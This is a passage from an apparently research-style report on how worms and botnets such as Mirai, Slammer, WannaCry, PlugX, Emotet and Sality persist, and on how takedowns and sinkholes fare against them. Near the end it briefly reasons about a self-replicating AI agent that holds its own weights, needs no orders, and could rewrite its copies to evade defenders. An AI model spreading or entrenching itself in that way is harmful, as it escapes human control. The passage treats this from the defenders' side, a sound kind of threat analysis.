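| Business, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine worked significantly better than doing nothing, while the emails had no measurable effect. The groups were small. Roughly 37 of 40 quarantined customers ended up clean, compared with 32 of 43 who were left alone. Only half of the email recipients whom the researchers later interviewed remembered getting the message.

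A surprising number of infections ended without the customer being notified. Some of the devices had probably been switched off, since more than a third of the infections in the group without notice disappeared within an hour. Businesses may restart their equipment less often, which would explain their slower recovery. If every infection had carried the same risk of ending, a median of 66 hours would have left only 3% of customers infected after 14 days, but the actual figure was 26%. Some of this gap may be due to reinfection, because Çetin and colleagues counted any customer who reappeared in the following 21 days as never having been clean. The rest suggests that Mirai, like Conficker, survived much longer on a minority of hosts.

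Many customers misunderstood the problem. About a third of those in quarantine said they had run a virus scanner on their PC, which can't clean a camera or a network storage unit. But around 40% also disconnected a device, and one customer claimed to have thrown theirs away.

In laboratory tests, Çetin and colleagues infected seven vulnerable devices with Mirai and restarted them, which stopped it on all seven. They then put the devices back on the internet, and six were infected again. The average time to reinfection ranged from under two minutes for a router to 47 minutes for a storage unit. The seventh device, a camera, stayed clean for 48 hours because it blocked further logins for half an hour after a failed one.

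The provider's customers were reinfected far less often than the laboratory devices. Of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier in 2017, only five showed signs of infection again during five months of monitoring. Some may have left the device unplugged or reset their router in a way that shielded the device from the internet. But that can't fully explain the result, because most customers who received no notice also stayed clean for at least three weeks after the experiment. The researchers found no satisfactory explanation. If other networks were similar, Mirai maintained its numbers mainly by infecting new devices and only rarely by reinfecting old ones.

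*Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* (Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) covers infections by Mirai and its descendants at 342 internet providers in 83 countries from January 2016 to May 2020. Infections peaked in late 2016, then declined to a fairly stable level from 2018 onwards. Providers with more subscribers had more infections, but the numbers could differ a thousandfold between providers of similar size.

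Many providers and their customers had closed off the network services through which Mirai spread, but this had no significant effect on infection levels. General security work seemed to help. The quarter of providers that had done most to reduce other infections on household devices had 48% lower Mirai rates than the quarter that had done least. For infections on ordinary computers, the difference was 29%. These are correlations, and Noroozian and colleagues could not separate the providers' efforts from their customers'. But the correlations are consistent with the quarantine experiment, and they suggest that the national programmes were weakest at getting owners to act once providers had been told about infected machines.

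Quarantine is also expensive for the provider. About half of the quarantined customers in the Dutch-led experiment called the help desk, some small businesses lost income, and a few customers threatened to leave. Providers have little reason to accept these costs to stop a program that mostly harms other people, and even less once nobody controls it.

### Devices that nobody patches

A device reaches the end of support when its maker stops issuing security fixes. It usually keeps working, so the owner may keep it for years. Restarting the device can still clear a program like Mirai from its memory, but any weakness discovered after support ends is likely to remain exploitable until someone replaces the device or disconnects it from the internet. Mirai could run on routers and cameras because it needed very little computing power, but these devices are far too weak to run a large AI model.

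The *Sinkhole HTTP Events Report* from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, which covers events up to March 2026, advises owners to restart devices to remove programs that are stored only in memory, and to replace equipment that is past its end of support. It also describes SocksEscort, a criminal service that sent its customers' traffic through hundreds of thousands of infected routers and cameras in homes and small offices. The service ran for years before an international police operation disrupted it in March 2026.

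Regular updates don't always help either. NCSC Ireland also describes BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of millions of Android devices. Many were infected before anyone bought them, so their owners never had a clean device to return to. Shadowserver, a non-profit that reports infections to network owners, has redirected the traffic of nearly 3 million of these devices to its own sinkhole servers.

NCSC Ireland doesn't say how many of the machines in either botnet were past their end of support, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem comes from missing fixes and how much from owners who never install them. Infections on network equipment can last for years. In May 2018 the FBI and its partners sinkholed VPNFilter, a program that had infected a very large number of these devices, and the FBI advised owners to restart them. Shadowserver was still sending out daily reports of infected devices in February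 2022 (Shadowserver, *News & Insights*). Shadowserver (2025) could still see BadCandy, a malicious program on Cisco network equipment, on about 15,000 devices on 3 November 2025, shortly after the Australian Signals Directorate had warned about it.

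## Worms that go on spreading after their operators leave

Owners keep cleaning, replacing and scrapping infected machines after a worm's operators leave. The worm survives these losses only if each copy carries everything it needs to infect the next machine. Slammer, WannaCry and one version of the spying program PlugX met this condition, but Mirai relied on its operators' servers to install each new copy.

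### How a worm replaces its losses

The condition for persistence is still b ≥ r, where b is the number of new copies per copy each month and r is the removal rate. Nobody adjusts b in an unmaintained worm, but it changes as the machines around it change. Roughly,

b = c × v

where c is the number of infection attempts a copy makes in a month, and v is the share of those attempts that reach a machine with the right weakness and no infection yet. The program's design largely fixes c, so the worm persists only while v is at least r/c.

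Suppose each copy of a worm tries a million random internet addresses a month and owners remove 20% of copies a month. To keep its numbers steady, the worm needs one address in five million to lead to a vulnerable machine. IPv4, the older and still common address system, has about 4.3 billion addresses, so the worm needs about 860 vulnerable machines. With fewer, it dwindles, even if hundreds of machines are still vulnerable.

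Owners lower v when they install the security fix or retire old computers. They raise it when they put an unpatched machine online or wipe an infected one without patching it. The worm can't change v, because a worm written to exploit a flaw in one product can't exploit a flaw in another.

### Slammer's long decline

Slammer never had an operator. It took no orders and did nothing except spread. It infected about 75,000 machines within minutes on 25 January 2003, according to *Slammer* (2023), a post by the network researcher John Kristoff on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry. It used a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database program that Microsoft had fixed about six months earlier. Like Mirai, Slammer stayed only in memory, so a restart removed it.

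The infected servers together made up to 55 million attempts a second, or about 730 each. At that rate, one server would make 1.9 billion attempts in a month. Even if owners had restarted every infected server once a month, three vulnerable servers within reach would have been enough for each infection to cause, on average, at least one more. The worm must have needed more than three in practice, because many networks blocked its traffic and owners had a reason to act quickly, since a handful of infected machines could overload a whole university's internet connection.

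The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, collects firewall logs from volunteers and counts the addresses that send traffic of Slammer's type. Shortt (2011), in *Port 1434*, and Ullrich (2016), in *Take Back Wednesday?*, give these daily figures:

| Period | Source addresses per day | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2004 | 20,000–30,000 | Ullrich |
| 1–10 March 2011 | 106–158 | Shortt |
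| 11–20 March 2011 | 30–52 | Shortt |
| November 2016 | about 50 | Ullrich |

From 2004 to early March 2011, the decline in Slammer's traffic fits a half-life of about a year, somewhat shorter than Conficker's. Then most of the remaining traffic vanished within days. Kaspersky's *The decline and fall of Slammer?* (2011) describes the same collapse in the security company's own data. The number of computers attacked each day had been at least 200,000 for months, then fell to about 15,000. The number of attacking machines fell from 711 on 8 March to 296 on 12 March.

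Nobody has explained this. The earthquake in Japan on 11 March came too late to be the cause, and Kaspersky had been seeing only about 150 attacked machines there. None of the monthly fixes Microsoft had just released concerned SQL Server, and servers that had gone without a fix since 2002 were unlikely to install new ones. Attacks fell in China, Russia, Brazil, the United States and Spain, and no known internet provider operates in all of them, which counts against the idea that a large provider began blocking the traffic.

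In the SANS figures, daily log entries per source fell from about 370 before the collapse to about 30 afterwards, so the busiest machines had gone. One reader who replied to Shortt, apparently from RWTH Aachen University, had traced two thirds of the Slammer traffic there over the previous day and a half to a single source. When so few machines produce most of the traffic, repairing a small number of them can make it look as though the worm has died out.

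The later sightings are harder to interpret. When Ullrich removed known research projects from one day's list in November 2016, 28 addresses remained. He couldn't tell whether those machines were infected or scanning the internet for some other study. In the same week Check Point, another security company, detected a large increase in Slammer attacks. The company's *April’s Most Wanted Malware* (2017) ranked the worm among its top three malicious programs, with 4% of businesses affected. These figures count attacks on customers' networks, and a surge in attacks doesn't require many infected servers, since a single one could attack much of the internet.

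Ullrich warned that a couple of survivors would be enough to infect new systems as they came online. The arithmetic supports him, because 50 servers scanning at the 2003 rate would find any particular vulnerable machine in about 33 hours on average.

By early 2023 Slammer seems to have died out on the public internet. Kristoff recorded traffic on about 300 widely scattered systems for several weeks and received no copies of the worm. If one infected server had been sending copies at the 2003 rate without being filtered, those systems should have received about 90 in three weeks. Copies may survive on private networks or behind filters, many of which network operators set up against Slammer in 2003 and never removed.

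In February 2026, a member of a mailing list for North American network operators wrote that Slammer and other old worms were still spreading. John (2026) replied that he had searched from many places a few years earlier and thought Slammer was dead. He said he would also be very surprised if Nimda or Code Red, two worms from 2001, were still around. John is probably Kristoff himself, so his reply adds no independent measurement.

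### Worms that vanished quickly

Slammer lasted well over eight years despite its destructive effect on networks, because a restarted server worked normally and could catch the worm again. Witty, a worm from March 2004, permanently damaged the computers it infected by gradually overwriting their disks. It spread among roughly 12,000 computers that ran certain security products. An infected computer eventually crashed and stopped spreading the worm, and it often could not start again. Witty therefore destroyed the machines it needed to spread, and there had been few of them to begin with.

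Other worms had a built-in end date. Welchia appeared in August 2003, and its author had programmed it to delete itself when the computer's clock reached 2004. Its lifespan is therefore poor evidence of how long vulnerable machines would have supported it.

The original WannaCry also stopped early, in its case because of a built-in off switch. WannaCry is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money to restore them. In May 2017 it spread as a worm among Windows computers that were missing an available security update. Each copy first checked whether a certain domain name was in use and shut down if it was. Computer Weekly credits Marcus Hutchins and Jamie Hankins with discovering the switch, which stopped the initial outbreak once researchers registered the name. The worm stays inactive only if its opponents keep the name registered and reachable.

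### WannaCry's altered copies

Altered versions of WannaCry outlived the original. In 2019 the security company Sophos examined 2,725 variants, and all of them could bypass the off switch. Ten altered versions accounted for 3.4 million detections, two thirds of the total. Sophos saw a working copy of the original only 40 times, and researchers' tests could explain all of those sightings.

The worm could not rewrite itself, so people probably changed the switch. But nobody had to manage the altered versions after that. Those that bypassed the switch could spread to unpatched machines, while unaltered copies shut down.

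The alterations also seem to have broken the encryption, according to Dark Reading's *WannaCry Detections At An All-Time High*. This probably helped the copies last, because someone who loses all their files will notice and clean the computer, but has much less reason to look if a copy only spreads. Computer Weekly reports that many of these variants acted as a crude vaccine against infection. Relying on them for protection was ill-advised, since the computer still lacked the fix and remained open to other attacks.

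Sophos blocked 4.3 million infection attempts in August 2019 and counted almost 7,000 variants, 80% of them new. As with Slammer, the number of attempts is a poor measure of how many machines were infected.

Among Kaspersky users who encountered ransomware, 7.80% encountered WannaCry in the second quarter of 2025 (*IT threat evolution in Q2 2025. Non-mobile statistics*) and 7.14% did in the second quarter of 2026 (*IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics*). WannaCry was the most common named family in both quarters, second only to a generic label for ransomware that Kaspersky did not assign to a family.

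WannaCry was still being detected regularly nine years after the outbreak. The percentages can't give a half-life, because they are shares of a total that also changes. If all ransomware attacks had halved in that year, WannaCry attacks could also have halved and still made up 7%. Kaspersky's figures also count attacks on computers that run its software, which may not have been infected, and they don't show how many of the detected copies arrived by spreading on their own.

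### PlugX and the seven-dollar address

PlugX gives its operator remote control of a Windows computer. Groups linked to China have used it since at least 2008. In 2020 one of them, which security companies call Mustang Panda, added the ability to spread by USB stick, probably to reach computers with no internet connection. An infected computer copied the worm to any stick someone plugged in. When a user opened the stick's contents on another computer, the worm infected that one too.

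*Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) traces the main file of this version to 7 July 2020. The worm was still turning up in new places more than two years later. *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* (Szappanos) reported outbreaks in Papua New Guinea in August 2022 and, by early 2023, in Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria.

All copies of this version took orders from one fixed internet address, which the operators gave up at some point. SecurityWeek reports that Sekoia, the French security company where Aimé and Meslay worked, thinks they probably did so because the worm had spread so uncontrollably that the server could no longer manage all the infected machines.

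In September 2023 Sekoia acquired the abandoned address for $7 and turned it into a sinkhole. The researchers expected a few thousand victims, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*, but over six months more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries contacted the server. It received about 1,000 requests a second, and 90,000 to 100,000 addresses contacted it on a typical day. In a one-day sample, about 15 countries accounted for more than 80% of the infections, and Nigeria, India, Iran, Indonesia and the United States were among the countries with the most.

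As with Conficker, the daily figure is the better measure of the worm's size, but it still counts addresses rather than machines, because this version of PlugX doesn't send an identifier for each machine. Aimé and Meslay called the worm's network essentially a small botnet.

SecurityWeek also reports an average of 20,000 new infections a day, which is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. Over six months that would come to 3.6 million, more than the 2.5 million addresses Sekoia saw. If 20,000 new infections a day kept the population steady at 100,000, the average infection would last five days, which is surprisingly short for a program that survives restarts. Many of the reported infections were probably machines that were already infected and had changed addresses.

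The worm was nevertheless replacing at least some of its losses. At Conficker's rate of decline, a population of 100,000 in September would have shrunk to about 78,000 by early April 2024, but the sinkhole still recorded just over 100,000 addresses in a day. Nobody knows exactly when the operators left, so the worm may have been running without them for much longer than those six and a half months.

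Anyone who held the address, or could intercept traffic to it, could still send commands to the infected machines. Aimé and Meslay warned that a dead botnet can be reused, and said they had used the same cheap method to gain control of addresses in other cases.

### Why PlugX is hard to remove

PlugX included a command to delete itself, and Sekoia found it could send this command from the sinkhole. The command removes the worm from the computer but not from infected USB sticks. Sekoia also developed a program that could remove the worm from a stick and restore the user's files to their normal place. This program worked only on sticks that were plugged in at the time, and it was more intrusive because it changed their contents.

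A copy on a USB stick in a drawer therefore has a removal rate close to zero. It needs no electricity or network to persist, and it can infect a clean computer years later. The sinkhole also can't reach infected computers on isolated networks, because they never contact it. Aimé and Meslay concluded that the way the worm spreads makes it "nearly unstoppable".

Sending the command also posed a legal problem for Sekoia, because it meant changing other people's computers in many countries without their permission. The company left the decision to national authorities and asked each for a list of networks to clean. It needed the lists because a computer in one country may connect to the internet through another.

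The Paris prosecutor's office began the removals on 18 July 2024 with support from Europol. The removals soon helped around a hundred victims in six European countries, The Hacker News (2024) reported. By December, 34 countries had asked for the sinkhole's records and 22 had expressed interest in removal, but only ten had carried it out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. The sinkhole had sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses, an average of nearly 11 each.

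That is about 6% of the number of addresses seen on an ordinary day. Sekoia was not surprised, because the countries that took part weren't the most heavily infected and some approved only certain networks. The campaign also relied mainly on the simple delete command, which left the USB sticks infected.

The American removals had a separate legal basis, a federal rule of criminal procedure that lets one judge authorise remote searches of damaged computers if they are in at least five court districts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the FBI obtained nine warrants from August 2024 onwards. By the time the last expired, on 3 January 2025, the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. Sekoia's total may include some of these, so the two figures can't safely be added.

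The FBI did not tell owners beforehand. In its *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, written in December 2024 for the last warrant, it argued that publicity could prompt the hackers to change the program. But French police at the time controlled the only address from which these copies took orders, so the hackers would have had difficulty changing the copies already installed. The FBI had tested the delete command and found it did not affect other files or functions.

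The affidavit also contains the best evidence of how removal affected the worm. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. Nearly four months after the first warrant, the FBI was still cleaning machines at a consistent rate and believed that many computers remained infected. If every infected computer had contacted the server daily and stayed clean afterwards, the FBI would have cleaned nearly all of them in the first few days. Some computers were probably offline for long periods. Others may have been reinfected from the same USB sticks, but the affidavit doesn't give a number.

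### The life of a fixed method

How long an unchanging worm lasts depends mostly on its target. Slammer needed unpatched copies of one generation of a database program, and those eventually ran out. WannaCry needs Windows computers that lack a fix from 2017, and enough of them evidently remain for it to circulate. PlugX relies on people opening files on USB sticks, a habit that no single security fix will remove, so it might outlast the other two. However, antivirus software can detect it, and it has not been spreading long enough to tell.

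A worm can keep spreading only while there are machines with the weakness it exploits, but it may stop sooner. WannaCry's kill switch stopped the original version while huge numbers of vulnerable machines remained, and only altered copies could go on infecting them. A worm that could find new weaknesses on its own would not be limited to one kind of target.

How long a worm survives also has little to do with how useful it is. Slammer was never useful to anyone, and a WannaCry copy with broken encryption gives its victim no reason to pay. PlugX stopped being useful to its operators when they gave up the control address, but its copies would have taken commands from whoever bought that address next.

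## What seizing the control servers does, and for how long

PlugX cost only $7 to take over because its operators had abandoned the control address. Police usually face operators who are still active and will move to new servers if they can, so a takedown has to cut every route between the operators and the infected machines at nearly the same time.

### The steps of a takedown

The operations against GameOver Zeus in 2014 and Emotet in 2021 have unusually detailed public records. GameOver Zeus stole banking passwords and had infected an estimated 500,000 to one million computers, according to the law firm Hunton. Emotet spread through spam email and installed other malicious programs, including ransomware.

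Investigators start by finding the servers and domains the botnet depends on. In the Emotet case, foreign police working with the FBI gained access to servers abroad. Those servers held the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, according to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. At this stage, the operators can still send orders to the botnet.

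The investigators then need legal authority to interfere with other people's domains and computers. In the GameOver Zeus case, a US judge granted an injunction after nobody appeared in court for the alleged hackers, the Associated Press (2014) reported. The judge also ordered the government to report within weeks on its progress in fixing the infected computers. The FBI requested its Emotet warrant, in Newman's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, under the same federal rule that it later used against PlugX. One country's courts can't authorise seizures everywhere, so the Emotet operation involved authorities in eight countries. Europol and Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together, coordinated it, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

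Once they have permission, defenders seize the servers and redirect the botnet's traffic to a sinkhole. This ends the operators' control but leaves the copies running. The takeover of GameOver Zeus began on 30 May 2014, according to the Shadowserver Foundation. In July, the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that all or nearly all of the active infected computers were communicating only with the government's substitute server. The same operation disabled Cryptolocker, a ransomware program that had to contact its own servers before encrypting a newly infected computer, but it did not restore earlier victims' files.

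Defenders also pass the sinkhole's records to internet providers, which can warn the owners. CRN's *DOJ* gives official figures of 200,407 GameOver Zeus infections in early June 2014 and 137,863 on 7 July, a fall of 31% in 31 days. If that rate had continued, the half-life would have been

h = 31 / log2(200,407 / 137,863) ≈ 57 days

That is about eight weeks, compared with about 18 months for Conficker. The decline probably slowed later, as Conficker's did.

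Only a removal command ends the copies themselves, and the police removed Emotet in two stages. In January 2021 they replaced the Emotet program on some of its servers with their own file, and infected computers downloaded it during a routine update. The file cut each computer off from the operators but left anything else Emotet had installed in place. On 25 April, the police made the copies of Emotet uninstall themselves, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021).

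### Takedowns and returns

The size column below mixes several measures, because police and companies publish different ones. "Return" means the first public sign of renewed activity, which may be very small.

| Botnet or program | Takedown | Reported size | Time to return | What brought it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus | May 2014 | 500,000 to 1 million computers | About 6 weeks | A new version, probably from the same operators |
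| TrickBot | October 2020 | 94% of core servers taken down | 7 months at most | Operators who kept infecting new machines |
| Emotet | January 2021 | 1.6 million computers | Almost 10 months | Its operators, with help from TrickBot |
| Qakbot | August 2023 | 700,000 computers | Under 4 months | A new email campaign |
| Lumma | May 2025 | 2,300 domains | Weeks | Operators who still had their central server |
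| DanaBot | May 2025 | Not published separately | 6 months | A new version with new control servers |
| BADBOX 2.0 | March 2025, partial | Over 10 million devices | Never fully stopped | Devices that were infected before sale |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | March 2026 | Over 3 million devices | Not known | |
| Glassworm | May 2026 | Four control channels | Not known | |
| StealC | June 2026 | Part of a seizure of over 300 servers | 5 months at most | Unclear |
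| Sality | August 2026 | Over 15,000 computers | Not known | |
| Gootloader | November 2026 | 25,000 computers since 2018 | Too early to tell | |

After the GameOver Zeus takedown, Brett Stone-Gross of the security company Dell SecureWorks warned that nothing stopped the operators from building a new botnet from scratch (eWEEK's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker*). A new version appeared in July, but it was tiny. Researchers who took over one of its domains on 11 July saw only 177 infected systems connect in 12 hours, according to Sophos.

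TrickBot recovered far more of its strength. Security companies took down 94% of its core servers in October 2020, yet it was the most common malicious program in Check Point's rankings in May, June and September 2021. Check Point researchers Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues counted more than 140,000 victims in the 11 months after the takedown.

TrickBot, which had survived an incomplete takedown, then helped Emotet return. On 14 November 2021, researchers found a new version of Emotet on a computer that already had TrickBot, according to a timeline by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The mass uninstall had wiped out the old Emotet copies, so the operators were rebuilding the botnet on machines that TrickBot had infected.

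The Qakbot operation in August 2023 cut off 700,000 computers. SC Media reported that a small email campaign began distributing Qakbot on 11 December. Some of the group's work may never have stopped. Cisco Talos linked the group to a ransomware campaign that continued throughout the takedown, and concluded that the FBI had not affected how the group delivered its emails. According to the Justice Department's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme*, the accused leader then stopped relying on a botnet and instead tricked companies' employees into granting access, as recently as January 2025.

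Lumma, which steals passwords and other data for criminals who pay to use it, recovered faster still. In May 2025 Microsoft and police in several countries blocked 2,300 of its domains and seized its control panel, according to SecurityWeek's *Lumma Stealer Malware Returns After Takedown Attempt*. Among Trend Micro's customers, the number of accounts Lumma targeted dipped only slightly and was back to normal by July. SC Media attributed the quick recovery to the authorities' failure to seize the central server. A takedown also does less damage to a program like Lumma because it can steal what it needs soon after infection, so it depends more on new victims than on a standing population. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) set the modest aim of slowing the attackers and reducing their profits, which even a short interruption partly achieves.

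DanaBot, a program that steals banking details, was a target of Operation Endgame, a series of international police actions that began in 2024. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) reports that the May 2025 action took down more than 300 servers and led to 20 international arrest warrants. Six months later, DanaBot was back with a new version and new control servers, according to *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption* (Paganini, 2025). Riehle's *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* also lists Qakbot and TrickBot as targets, both of which had already been through a takedown.

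### BADBOX 2.0 and the supply of infected devices

BADBOX 2.0 can keep gaining new copies after a takedown, because many of its devices are infected before anyone buys them. Researchers detected the first BADBOX in late 2022 (The Hacker News, 2025). After a disruption in 2023, the operators changed their targets and tactics, which led to BADBOX 2.0 (Claremont Graduate University, 2025). It compromised more than 10 million devices, which its operators used for advertising fraud and other crimes. All of them ran an open-source form of Android without Google's security protections (Google, *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet*, 2025).

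Google, Shadowserver and several security companies partly disrupted the botnet in March 2025. SecurityWeek reported that they could not yet disrupt it completely because the devices were infected in the supply chain. Redirecting traffic cuts off devices already in people's homes, but a factory or distributor can still ship more infected devices that contact a different server.

In January 2026 the FBI and Google were still looking for the people behind BADBOX 2.0, according to Krebs on Security (2026). By then the operators of Kimwolf, a rival botnet, had shared a screenshot suggesting that they had broken into BADBOX 2.0's control panel. Two months later, the United States, Canada and Germany took down the servers of four botnets, including Kimwolf, that had together compromised more than three million devices (Krebs on Security, *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks*, 2026).

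### The other operations of 2026

StealC, which also steals passwords, was a target of Operation Endgame twice in 2026. The June action disrupted it and two other programs, seized over 300 servers and froze more than €41 million in cryptocurrency (Witts, 2026, *Europol, Microsoft, And Industry Partners Recover 27 Million Stolen Credentials*). In November the police took down another 102 StealC servers (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). Either the operators had set up new servers in those five months or the first action had missed many of the old ones.

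The November action also targeted Gootloader, which had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018 and given ransomware groups access to them. American authorities removed it from over 100 servers, including hacked websites, and seized domains, according to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). Cleaning those servers removes a source of new infections, but owners of infected computers still have to clean them, and Shadowserver is helping to notify those owners.

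State-backed operators may have even more reason to rebuild. When the United States disrupted QScan and QTRouter, two Chinese espionage systems, Uren (2026) argued in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that such botnets were too useful for Beijing to give up soon.

### Why some botnets come back

In most cases where a botnet is known to have returned, its operators were still active and rebuilt what they had lost. Conficker and PlugX, whose operators had left, kept many running copies but did not become working tools again. The clearest comparison is between Conficker, which nobody revived although it kept a large population for years, and Emotet, which returned within seven months of the police uninstalling nearly every copy. A surviving population is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a botnet to regain its function.

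Part of this pattern is true by definition, because a botnet that waits for orders can't do anything new until somebody sends them. An abandoned botnet can safely be called dead only while defenders hold its control address, as they do with PlugX. Surviving copies can also help operators who lose their servers, as happened with Srizbi.

Two abandoned botnets are too few for a statistical test, and the two groups differ in other ways, including arrests. Police arrested some of the people involved in Emotet (Desai, 2021, *Return of Emotet malware*), and Emotet was gone the longest of the botnets in the table that are known to have returned. Just after the takedown, an expert told Schaffer that Emotet's chances of returning depended on how important the arrested people were and whether anyone else had the source code. The arrests, the uninstall, or both may have delayed its return.

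Lumma provides some evidence that exposing the people behind a criminal service can hurt it more than seizing its domains. The May 2025 takedown caused only a slight dip in activity. Later that year, somebody published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. According to Trend Micro, activity then fell markedly and many customers moved to rival programs, including StealC, but activity was rising again by late October.

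Profit is another difference. Qakbot's operators reportedly received about $58 million in ransom payments between October 2021 and April 2023, and police seized $8.6 million at the takedown, according to Sophos. The seizure amounted to less than three months' average income, so the group had good reason to continue. Operators are more likely to abandon a botnet that earns little or has become hard to manage, as PlugX apparently had. Their absence may therefore be partly due to the botnet's low value, which would also discourage others from reviving it.

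Large botnets are more likely to become known because police and journalists concentrate on them. A botnet's return also makes news, while its permanent disappearance usually doesn't, so the table can show how quickly determined operators recover but not what share of takedowns fail.

### Networks with no central server

Some botnets have no control server to seize. In a peer-to-peer botnet, infected machines pass orders to each other, and the operator can introduce a new order through any of several machines. *SoK* (2013), by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, is the main comparison of such networks. It found 11 active in November 2012, from four families: Sality, ZeroAccess, Kelihos and a peer-to-peer version of Zeus usually called GameOver Zeus.

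Rossow and colleagues modelled each botnet as a graph, with points for the machines and lines showing which machines know about each other. A defender can try to redirect those lines to a sinkhole or break the network into isolated pieces. Breaking it up is hard to reverse and leaves nobody able to reach the machines, so the researchers preferred sinkholes, which also record infections. They tested prototypes of these countermeasures on live botnets.

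Sality and Zeus strongly resisted sinkholing, while Kelihos and ZeroAccess had serious weaknesses. Every botnet in the study was vulnerable to at least one of the countermeasures. Defenders usually could not send a removal command, because all the active botnets checked that orders came from their real operator.

A botnet's resistance to disruption was a poor guide to how long it lasted. ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived families, although Rossow and colleagues thought it fairly easy to sinkhole in principle. Researchers sinkholed Kelihos in September 2011 and again in March 2012, but a new version was running by the time of their study. Defenders disrupted Kelihos again in 2017, three years after they disrupted GameOver Zeus, which was much more resistant. Miner, a small botnet that mined bitcoins, stopped operating after eight months.

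The study also shows how hard it is to count machines that have no common server. Researchers can ask each machine which others it knows, or they can join the network and wait for machines to contact them. For Sality, the first method found less than 3% of the addresses that the second did. The second method still counts addresses, which can overstate the number of machines. In one day, Zeus used 193,495 addresses but only about 140,000 machine identifiers.

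Some newer botnets can receive orders in several ways. Glassworm, which stole login details from software developers, had four separate control channels. CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver disrupted all four at the same time on 26 May 2026, according to TechRadar's *Adversaries are no longer just targeting products* (2026). If they had missed one, the operators might have used it to restore the others.

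### How Sality lasted, and how it ended

Sality began in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files, and its peer-to-peer version appeared in early 2008. It spread whenever people copied infected files between computers or carried them on removable drives, so new infections needed no effort from the operator. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) attributes its long survival to this and to the lack of a central server.

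On 31 August 2026 CrowdStrike, police and other partners cut the operator off by replacing the infected machines' contacts with sinkholes. Authorities in four countries also acted against domains from which the machines could have fetched new programs, according to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike, who co-wrote *SoK*, called it the company's most complex takedown (The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*).

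Sality's operator could send other programs to the infected machines but could not update how those machines communicated, because a new version would have competed with the old one for the same files and split the botnet. Any weakness in the original design was therefore permanent, which gave defenders plenty of time to prepare. CrowdStrike found the machines behaving just as they had 20 years earlier.

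By then most of the botnet was gone. Rossow and colleagues had recorded about 1.01 million Sality addresses in one day in November 2012, while the 2026 operation found just over 15,000 machines. If each address were one machine, the half-life over those 13.8 years would be about 2.3 years. Using the Zeus ratio to convert addresses to machines raises that to about 2.5 years. On either estimate, ordinary losses had removed around 98% of the population before the takedown, even though Sality still had an operator and could still spread. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports more than 11 million addresses, but that total covers the botnet's whole life.

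The takedown stopped the operator from installing anything new, but programs already on the machines remain active. The operator had used one of them, which redirects cryptocurrency payments, to steal at least $150,000. Sality itself can presumably still infect files on those machines. The police announced no arrests, and The Record reported that it was unclear whether the operator would try to rebuild.

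### When there is no central point to shut off

The peer-to-peer cases suggest that removing the central server makes a takedown slower and harder but not impossible. Rossow and colleagues rated both GameOver Zeus and Sality as highly resistant, yet GameOver Zeus lasted less than three years after its peer-to-peer version appeared, while Sality lasted more than 18. The difference may have had more to do with takedown priorities than design, since GameOver Zeus stole from bank accounts on a large scale and Sality's known earnings were small.

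The machines in both networks still had to stay in touch with each other to be useful to the operator, which let defenders redirect their communications and find infected computers. Slammer took no orders, so seizing a server could not have stopped it. A self-replicating AI agent could also work without orders if each copy held its own model weights and decided for itself what to do. Defenders would then have to remove the copies one by one or cut off something they all needed, such as money or rented computers. They might also have no sinkhole traffic from which to count the copies.

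Because nobody could change Sality's design, defenders could still use in 2026 a weakness they had found in 2012. Kelihos was easier to disrupt, but its operators kept changing it, so researchers had to keep studying it. An AI agent that could rewrite its own copies might also force researchers to keep studying it, even without any operators.

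## How much human work keeps a botnet running

Operators who keep changing their botnet, as Kelihos's did, have to do the work themselves or pay someone else to. The best evidence on how much work this takes comes from interviews with people who ran criminal services and from the leaked chats of the ransomware group Conti.

### The staff behind booters

For *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues (2020) interviewed people who ran booters. Booters are paid services that flood a website or a rival gamer's connection with traffic until it drops offline. Some get that traffic from a botnet, and others misuse other people's badly configured machines. The researchers recruited interviewees on the booters' own websites and chat channels and held 11 interviews, some with small groups. They also searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from 25 forums and chat channels,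 some dating back to 2002.

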